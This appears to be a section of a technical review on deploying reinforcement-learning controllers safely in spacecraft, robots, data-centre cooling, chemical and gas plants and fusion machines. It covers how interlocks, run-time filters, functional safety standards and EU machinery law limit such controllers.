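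Spacecraft that move around other objects are harder to protect than those that only turn in place, because they also need limits on position and speed. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested filters with such limits on drones that were controlled by trained networks and stood in for inspection spacecraft.

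In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) used a trained network to control the position and orientation of Astrobee, a free-flying robot, aboard the International Space Station. The demonstration showed that a policy trained on Earth could control a robot in microgravity, but it did not test how well a filter enforces limits.

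### Which limits hold on real machines

Limits on commands are the easiest to enforce. The H1's policy, like Bolt's, commands joint positions rather than torques, but the filter computes the torques, so the torque limit becomes a limit on the command. Torque violations disappeared. Joint range limits were also enforced reliably on both the arm and the humanoid, because they are fixed and the joints' sensors measure position directly.

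Joint speed and g-force depend on how the machine responds to a command, so errors in the model can cause small violations. Engineers can reduce these by adding a margin or improving the model.

Safety limits are much less reliable when they depend on perception. The F-16's filter and AEGIS use similar mathematics, but the F-16's forbidden area was a line on a map, while AEGIS had to find its obstacle in camera images. If the software picks the wrong object, a faster solver or a stricter barrier function will not help. Filters that estimate safety from a humanoid's cameras and laser scanners have the same problem.

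Safety is harder still to ensure around other people, because the filter has to allow for what they might do next. The F-16's filter could override its own pilot but could not control other aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance for future work. Wu and colleagues trained their four-legged robot's filter against an opponent that tried to make it fail, but the robot still broke a rule in 10 to 12% of simulated games.

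A person on the track would pose the same difficulty for the cart. At 4 m/s, the cart needs 4 m and two seconds to stop before a wall. If a person is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, they will cover another 3 m in that time, so the filter has to start braking when they are 7 m away. If they might run at 3 m/s, it has to start at 10 m. Even then, the filter can only ensure that the cart has stopped before they meet, because the person can still run into it.

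## What has been shown in industrial plants, buildings and fusion machines?

Learned controllers have run far longer in plants and buildings than on robots. One has operated part of a Japanese chemical plant for more than four years, while many robot tests lasted minutes. But these plants already had alarms, limits and automatic shutdowns, so a clean safety record may have little to do with how engineers trained the controller.

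### Where a policy sits in a plant

Most plants respond slowly. A water temperature can take many minutes to settle after a new command, which leaves time for a long calculation or for a person to check the decision. But the effects of a bad decision may also appear only much later. At the two sites where Luo and colleagues controlled chillers, no chiller could switch on or off more than once every two hours, so a decision to switch one off had to take into account whether the others could meet the cooling demand for the next 24 control periods.

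The variables also interact. Cooling towers get rid of the heat that the chillers remove from a building. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less. The best balance changes with the weather, the demand for cooling and the number of machines running.

Plants handle this complexity with layers of control. PID controllers hold each temperature, flow or liquid level at a target value, called its set point. An operator or a supervisory program chooses the set points. Interlocks, which work separately from both, block dangerous combinations of commands or shut equipment down when a measurement passes a limit. A trained policy usually takes over choosing the set points, so the other layers can still limit or block its commands.

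In such an arrangement, the cart's policy would only set a target speed, and an ordinary speed controller would work the motor and brakes. Software would cap that target at 2√d m/s, the highest speed from which the cart can stop within the distance d. A separate switch beside the track would apply the brakes if the cart passed it too fast. The policy could then make the trip slow or wasteful, but it could cause a collision only if the brakes were weaker than the engineer assumed or the protection failed.

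However, a limit on a set point can be stricter or looser than the same limit on the result. At one of the chiller sites, the water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C), and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. A set point of 45°F therefore produced water at 43°F. The reinforcement learning agent learned to save energy with a set point of 47°F, which brought the supply to exactly 45°F. Capping the set point at 45°F would have blocked this, although it was harmless. If the chiller's sensor had read lower than the one in the pipe, the same cap would have allowed a violation.

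### Data centres: from advice to direct control

The best-known results come from Google's data centres. Google (2016) developed the first version with its AI laboratory DeepMind. Neural networks recommended cooling settings, and further networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommendations would keep the site within its limits. Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, equivalent to a 15% cut in the site's total non-computing energy use. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility.

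Operators had to carry out the first version's recommendations themselves and found this too much work. The second version therefore controlled the cooling directly, as described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Every five minutes, it predicted the effects of many possible actions, discarded those whose predicted effects were too uncertain, and checked its chosen action against a list of limits from the operators. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the site would return smoothly to its ordinary rules.

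Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. They restricted the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. They measured the improvement against the sites' past performance, so other changes at the sites could explain part of it.

There is some doubt about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as unconfirmed, because the controller might have used a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind and Google, call it reinforcement learning and describe their own algorithm as similar. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because this system, like the one in the Indiana house, learns to predict and then searches for the best action.

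### Two buildings in detail

The chiller experiments are better documented. No policy network chooses the action. In each period, the software generates about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy all 59 limits on the commands. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use and the 24 limited readings for each candidate over the next 15 minutes. For a reading with an upper limit u, a candidate survives if

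μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their spread and α is 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F. A candidate with a predicted maximum of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.5°F passes, because the sum is 44.7°F. One with a lower prediction of 44.0°F but a spread of 1.3°F fails.

The software usually picks the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of periods it explores instead, favouring promising options whose effects it predicts with less certainty. The networks retrain every day on the new data, so the system learns while controlling the real building.

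This is masking with a learned model, and it keeps the readings within their limits only if the model's predictions are right. Luo and colleagues had considered penalties but found it very hard to get specific values from the people who ran the buildings. When every candidate was ruled out, or a reading went too far past its limit, control returned to the building's rule-based program. Operators had to switch the learned control on and could switch it off whenever they were uncomfortable with it.

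Each test lasted three months, with the learned system and the rule-based program controlling the equipment on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based program beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy demand, because the equipment ran near full capacity and the learned system had few options to choose from.

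The learned system kept the readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based program did. Neither had a perfect record, partly because some limits were tighter than the building needed. The managers had never had to write their limits down so exactly, and some combinations of limits left no permitted action. In other cases, engineers noticed that the rule-based program was violating the new limits, so they relaxed those limits.

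The building's rule-based program had repeated many of the same settings, so networks trained on its records learned to ignore the action and predict from the state alone. Although their average error looked good, the engineers caught the fault by testing whether the predictions followed a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy used by running too many chillers at low demand. They eventually trained only on data from the learned system's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much from the old program.

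Alternating days makes this a stronger test than a before-and-after comparison. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that it consists of two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

### Later cooling systems

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a system that has adjusted the airflow into the company's data centres since 2021. Most of these sites must stay between 18 and 30°C, with relative humidity between 13 and 80%. The system learned in a simulator, and in one pilot region it cut the supply fans' energy use by an average of 20%.

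*Deploying reinforcement learning based economizer optimization at scale*, from Amazon, applies reinforcement learning to set points for economizers, which cool a building with outside air when the weather allows. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) combines recorded data with physical knowledge, because data centres often lack a reliable simulator. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21% from learning on recorded data in a production data centre.

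These percentages are hard to compare, and the Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that they may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites. Meta's figure is a share of fan energy, Google's is a share of all cooling energy, and Luo and colleagues' is a share of the chiller plant's energy. The same percentage cut also saves less at a site that is already efficient. Google reports that its data centres used 0.09 watts of overhead for every watt of computing in 2025, compared with an industry average of 0.54. Cutting all overhead by 30% would save about 10.5% of the total electricity at an average site but only 2.5% at one of Google's.

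*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deploying them. The companies' reports establish that learned cooling control is in regular use, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it saves.

### A distillation column

At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, one column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. PID and more advanced conventional controllers had not managed to hold the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, sponsored by the control company Yokogawa, quotes an ENEOS manager as saying that the team did not want to replace conventional controllers where they worked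 well.

The engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it. If they could not explain the controller's behaviour, or saw no clear energy benefit, they went back to training. For the next six months, the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.

Direct control began with a 35-day test from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The controller set the valves throughout, with no manual takeover and no product that failed its specification. Some operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall operators phoning to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level, and the staff would like to narrow this to 2%.

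ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of operation through outdoor temperature swings of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control. This figure covers only the steam that had been keeping the column's level steady. The companies reported it themselves, and they do not describe an alternate-day comparison like the one in the chiller tests.

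The companies' accounts differ on a point that matters for robustness. According to the 2023 announcement, the same control model was still usable after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The later account describes a new, more stable version that started work in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both can be true if the old model still worked and the engineers chose to improve it, but then the long operating record comes from more than one policy.

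The design applied limits through the reward and during operation. A professor who helped develop the algorithm credits its reliability to a reward that closely reflects knowledge of the process. During operation, rule-based limits restricted the controller's outputs, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could stop the controller and return to conventional control. No cost budget or Lagrange multiplier appears in any of the accounts.

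The controller also uses a kernel method rather than a deep network. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed its algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two states are, and the method uses it to estimate the value of an action from what happened in similar states. The column is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can run part of a plant for years, but it does not show that a deep network could do the same.

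### A gas plant

Yokogawa used the same algorithm on a larger process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas by washing it with a liquid containing amines. Steam then drives the acid gases out of the liquid so that the plant can reuse it. Several coordinated learned controllers run the process.

Engineers trained the controllers in a simulator, tested them and introduced them in three phases, section by section. They connected the controllers to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks remained intact.

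Yokogawa (2025) reports cutting amine and steam use by 10 to 15% and power use by about 5%, with far fewer manual interventions. These are initial company figures from an installation still under evaluation. The announcement does not give the comparison's length or baseline, and changes in the incoming gas or the weather could affect all three numbers.

### Heating the plasma at DIII-D

Fusion machines have layers of control like those in an industrial plant, but there is far less time to react because some plasma instabilities grow within a millisecond. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), a shared framework for learned controllers that Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues built at the DIII-D tokamak.

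The framework is the highest of three levels. A controller at this level might request a total heating power from the particle beams. The middle level calculates how to switch the individual beams to deliver that power, and can reject the request if it exceeds the configured limits. The lowest level converts the result into voltages and other hardware commands.

PACMAN also checks the data before any model uses it, for example whether a temperature is above zero, whether the latest reading is too old and whether the calculation of the plasma's shape has converged. If an essential measurement fails, the model does not run, and any controller that depends on it sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting requests, PACMAN passes on neither and alerts the operators. It also clamps every request to a fixed range.

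Sending no command is a weak fallback. If the distance sensor failed while the cart was moving at 4 m/s and the motor received no further commands, the cart would coast into the wall. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that future versions could start a planned shutdown of the plasma instead.

In the reinforcement learning experiment, a policy trained in a simulator had to create internal transport barriers, which are regions of the plasma where heat escapes slowly, and make the plasma pressure follow a target. One network estimated the state of the barriers and selected one of three others to set the microwave heating power and the power of the beams aimed at the plasma's centre and away from it. The networks ran in 0.8 ms, well within the 50 ms control period. Their outputs alone determined the heating, within the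 fixed limits. The experiment shows that such a policy can run inside the protective layers, but it does not show how well those layers would contain a bad policy.

Other controllers in PACMAN rely less on learning. One network predicts tearing modes, instabilities that disturb the magnetic field and degrade the plasma. According to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), it can do so about 200 ms in advance. When the predicted probability passes 10%, a hand-written rule turns one microwave source toward the region where the instability would form, and at 20% it turns a second. An engineer can read and change that rule without retraining the network.

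### Direct control of the magnets

The DIII-D magnetic controller by Subbotin and colleagues had much more direct authority, because it commanded the magnet coils' power electronics itself.

The researchers handed over control gradually. They tested the policy at the end of experiments, so a failure would not spoil other scientists' work. At first it ran for half a second, with a separate, faster controller stabilising the plasma's vertical position. In the next test it ran for three seconds, longer than any training episode. They switched the fast controller off partway through, and the policy performed as well without it.

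In that longer test, however, the outer edge of the plasma moved significantly closer to the wall. The heating was stronger than in the experiment used as the training reference, and the policy's coil currents were 15% lower in total. Training episodes ended if the plasma strayed more than 16 cm from its target, but the reward had no term for the wall.

Later controllers, trained with a better treatment of plasma pressure, did not drift this way when the heating changed. Over 11 experiments, one of them usually kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm. The vertical position of the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, was typically off by about 4 cm because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the current near the plasma's edge.

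Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a power plant could treat the range of conditions covered in training as normal operation and trigger machine protection outside it. The plant's safety would then depend on detecting in time that the plasma had left that range, and on a protection system that works independently of the policy.

### Using the policy only for planning

A policy can also be useful without controlling the machine. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained one to plan how to shut down the plasma in SPARC, a tokamak then under development. A disruption, a sudden loss of control of the plasma, could put some planned fusion power plants out of action for months. The shutdown has to lower the plasma current from 8.7 million amperes to below 2 million, where a disruption does much less harm, while keeping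 eight other quantities within limits.

Physicists are not certain where those limits are, so the policy receives them as inputs. An engineer can tighten a limit and get a new plan without retraining the policy. Running the policy in simulation under many physical conditions produces a library of command sequences. Engineers can examine each sequence, test it in a more detailed simulator and program only the approved ones into the machine.

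For the cart, the library might contain one braking plan for a dry track and another for a wet one. An engineer can check both with a short calculation. But a fixed plan does not react to surprises, such as a track that turns out to be wet after the operator has picked the dry plan.

So far the evidence comes only from simulation. The policy learned in a fast model and then completed the shutdown within its limits in a more detailed simulator called RAPTOR. Wang and colleagues had fitted the fast model to 336 RAPTOR simulations, so this tested transfer only between two closely related models.

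### How much authority the policy had

The table orders the cases roughly from least to most authority.

| Case | What the learned system decided | What could stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC library (simulation only) | Command sequences, planned in advance | Engineers approve each sequence |
| Google, 2016 | Recommended cooling settings | Operators carried them out |
| Google, 2018 | Cooling settings every five minutes | Local checks, operators, return to ordinary rules |
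| Chillers in two buildings | 12 settings every five minutes | Building management system, operators, return to ordinary rules |
| ENEOS column | Two valve settings | Rule-based limits, interlocks, operators |
| Fadhili gas plant | Control of acid gas removal | The plant's existing safety functions |
| PACMAN experiment | Heating power every 50 ms | Fixed limits, lower-level controllers |
| DIII-D magnets | 18 coil commands every 250 microseconds | Fixed command range, short tests |

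The kind of protection that is possible depends largely on the time between commands. An operator can review a valve setting that changes every 15 minutes, but coil commands in a fusion machine come too fast for anyone to review. Fast machines therefore need automatic protection that engineers have prepared in advance.

In most of these cases, that protection came from fixed ranges, interlocks and a return to the old controller, which are conventional engineering measures that would work the same way with any other source of commands. The cooling systems are a partial exception because learned predictions also helped to reject unsafe actions, but those predictions came with no guarantee and were backed up by ordinary checks. Constrained training with multipliers is rare in the field. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes one real-world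 case that explicitly used it.

A plant's safety record cannot show how safe its policy is, because other layers can correct or stop the policy. How often they had to do so would be a better measure. The 35 days without a manual takeover at ENEOS are encouraging, but the companies do not report how often the rule-based limits changed a command.

That number matters even when the interlocks are reliable, because an interlock that shuts down a process stops production. Constrained training could make shutdowns rarer, as the rotation penalty was meant to do on the InnoCube satellite.

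## How do safety standards treat a trained controller?

Engineers who build dangerous computer-controlled machines usually follow the methods of functional safety, which long predates deep learning. These methods rely on protective equipment that works separately from the ordinary controller, so a trained policy can run a machine without proof that the policy itself is safe. This argument is weaker when the protective equipment also depends on a neural network, or when the machine has no simple way to stop safely.

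### Hazards, safety functions and failure rates

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the machine could hurt someone and estimate how likely and how serious each one is. They try to remove each hazard through the design, for example by fitting a cart with a motor too weak to exceed walking pace. They then add protective devices against the remaining risks and warn users about any that are left.

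A safety function is a specific task that brings a machine to a safe state or keeps it there, such as applying an emergency brake when the cart is too close to the wall for its speed. IEC 61508, the basic international standard, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a safety function may fail. Engineers keep the safety function independent of ordinary control so that a single fault cannot disable both.

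Suppose the cart's ordinary controller fails to brake in time once a year, and a person is in the way one time in ten. Without further protection, the cart would hit someone about once in ten years. If the company tolerates one such accident per cart every 5,000 years, the emergency brake may fail at most once in every 500 times that the cart needs it, which corresponds to SIL 2. At that rate, a company with 1,000 carts would still expect an accident every five years.

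### Why testing the policy is rarely enough

Now suppose the cart has no emergency brake, so the policy has to meet the same target alone. It can then fail to brake at most once in 500 years, or once in a million hours if the cart operates 2,000 hours a year. Showing that the policy meets this limit with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours without a failure. A hundred carts running day and night would need 3.4 years, and retraining the network would restart the count.

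Even the four years of learned control at the ENEOS chemical plant are only about 35,000 hours. If one unchanged policy had run all that time without a dangerous failure, that would show only that such failures happen less than once in about 12,000 hours.

The emergency brake is much easier to test. About 1,500 successful stops in a row show, with the same confidence, that it fails less than once in 500 attempts. At one stop a minute, this takes 25 hours, although the tests have to include wet tracks, heavy loads and worn brakes in realistic proportions.

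For ordinary software, engineers write a specification, trace each hazard to the code that deals with it, and test the code against the specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explains why this method works badly for machine learning. Training data take the place of a specification, so engineers have no individual statements to check the network against. They also cannot test each protective measure separately, because extra training against one risk may change how the network handles another.

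Engineers testing a reinforcement learning policy may also lack a reliable way to tell whether a result is correct. A collision is an obvious failure of the cart's policy, but it is harder to say whether the policy was right to slow down 20 m from the wall. TR 5469 suggests comparing the network with a well-tested alternative, or changing the design so that the risk no longer depends on the network.

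### Treating the policy as untrusted

This change produces the same arrangement as Simplex, in which a trusted system guards an untrusted one. How strictly engineers have to treat the network then depends on its role. TR 5469 gives an example classification with four main levels, which would apply to the cart roughly as follows.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system | A network decides when to apply the emergency brake |
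| B | Used only to develop the safety system | A network helps engineers choose the brake's settings |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A policy drives the cart, and bad driving triggers the brake more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer predicts next month's orders |

The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Deep networks usually belong to class II or III. Learning during operation is acceptable only at level D.

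A driving policy is hard to place at level D because it affects how often the cart needs its emergency brake. A policy trained with a filter may learn to accelerate until the filter intervenes on every trip. At ten trips an hour, the cart would then need the brake 20,000 times a year instead of once. To keep the accident rate the same, the brake could fail only once in ten million attempts, a rate too low to verify with a day of test stops. The safety case therefore has to limit how often the policy triggers the brake, or engineers have to design the brake for constant use. If the policy keeps learning, constant use is the safer assumption, because past driving does not show how often a future version will trigger the brake.

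Aviation has formal guidance for this arrangement. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes run-time assurance, in which a protective system limits a complex function that has not been assured by traditional methods. According to the AI Standards Hub, the protective components must meet the assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment. In its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the aerospace company Collins accepts that the learned component may still behave in surprising ways and relies on the surrounding design to keep this from affecting safety.

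ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots revised in 2025, covers functions such as protective stops and monitored speed limits. Engineers can use these around a trained policy as they would around any other program. However, TR 5469 warns that simple limits on a network's output can restrict it so much that the network merely copies the limiter's behaviour.

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current, and the third should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes class I software, and class II software if it also meets the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469. Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

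### When the protection is learned too

The safety case works because engineers can verify a stopping-distance formula and a brake. If a second neural network decides when to brake, it belongs to level A, and engineers face the same problems with it as with the policy. TR 5469 allows a monitor that uses AI, but engineers must justify that it is independent enough of the system it monitors. Triggering the brake when a network's confidence is low is not enough, because a network can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

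Learned perception causes the same problem even if the braking rule is simple. Suppose the emergency brake uses the stopping-distance formula but detects people with a camera and a neural network. If the network misses one person in 100, the brake fails at least five times as often as the target allows, however good the formula is. The AEGIS filter for robot arms failed mainly for this reason.

The risk is greater if the policy and the brake share a camera, because glare that hides a person makes both fail at once. The earlier calculation assumed that the brake would still work in 499 of 500 cases where the policy failed, and that assumption no longer holds.

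TR 5469 recommends diversity, such as different sensors, training data and development teams. On the cart, a laser scanner that measures distance directly could trigger the brake while the policy uses the camera. The scanner would also stop the cart for a drifting plastic bag, so the company would have to accept some unnecessary stops. But a scanner cannot replace learned perception everywhere, and a household robot that has to tell a hot pan from a cold one, or a child from a large toy, may need a neural network for the safety function itself.

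### European law

EU law also distinguishes between controlling a machine and protecting people from it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It does not cover aircraft or most road vehicles, which have their own rules. Its strictest assessment procedures apply to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and to machines with such systems built in. An outside body has to assess them, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A cart with a trained policy and a conventional emergency brake would probably avoid this requirement, provided the policy performs no safety function, but a cart with a learned brake might not.

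The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The phrase seems to describe a system that keeps learning, but the certification company Intertek (2025) also includes evolution that happened in training and whose effects appear in operation, so even a reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights could count. The European Commission may settle the question in its guide to the regulation, but the chapters released so far are drafts that may still change, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions.

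Other requirements apply to the control system as a whole. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Even while learning, the machine must not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. Software could comply if it made the cart's filter brake earlier as the brakes wear, but would not if it mistakenly raised the assumed braking strength.

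The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for high-risk AI in machines. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 removed most of this overlap (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For aircraft, the amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components.

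The amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that only optimises performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that saves energy in a cooling plant would usually fall outside the definition. The cart's policy is a less clear case, because its failure would endanger people if the cart had no emergency brake. The definition does not settle whether a separate brake is enough to exclude the policy.

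### What counts as a safe state

All of this assumes that engineers know which state the protection should bring the machine to. For the cart, that state is a standstill, held by a brake that springs closed when the power fails. But even the cart can tip its load if it brakes too hard. A load whose centre of mass is 1.5 m above a base 0.5 m long starts to tip when the cart brakes at about 1.6 m/s². The emergency brake then has to be gentler than the cart's maximum of 2 m/s², so stopping from 4 m/s takes at least 5 m instead of 4 m.

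Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A machine needs no emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. A machine must also not drop anything it is holding, even in a power cut. A robot arm that holds a metal plate with an electromagnet therefore cannot just switch everything off. It could stop moving but keep the magnet powered, with a battery or a mechanical latch as backup.

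The right response can also change during a task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an industrial robot partway through an action can create new risks, and recommends interrupting the robot at random points in testing and comparing its response with an approved plan.

A walking humanoid has no equivalent of the cart's brake. If its motors lose power mid-step, it falls, and a robot 1.8 m tall could hit someone standing well over a metre away. The robot could crouch or sit down instead, but this requires power, balance and working joints. Designers can also keep people out of reach of a fall, but this rules out many of the jobs companies want humanoids for.

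An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. The level turn that protected the F-16 in the VISTA tests keeps the aircraft safe only for a time, and a pilot or another controller must then take over. The protection therefore has to work for much longer than on the cart. A one-hour diversion gives the equipment 1,800 times as long to fail as a two-second stop.

The fallback also becomes harder to verify. A humanoid may need a second neural network to sit down safely from an awkward position, because no simple rule covers every posture. That network would then be part of the safety function, so engineers would have to produce the kind of evidence for it that they had hoped to avoid producing for the policy.
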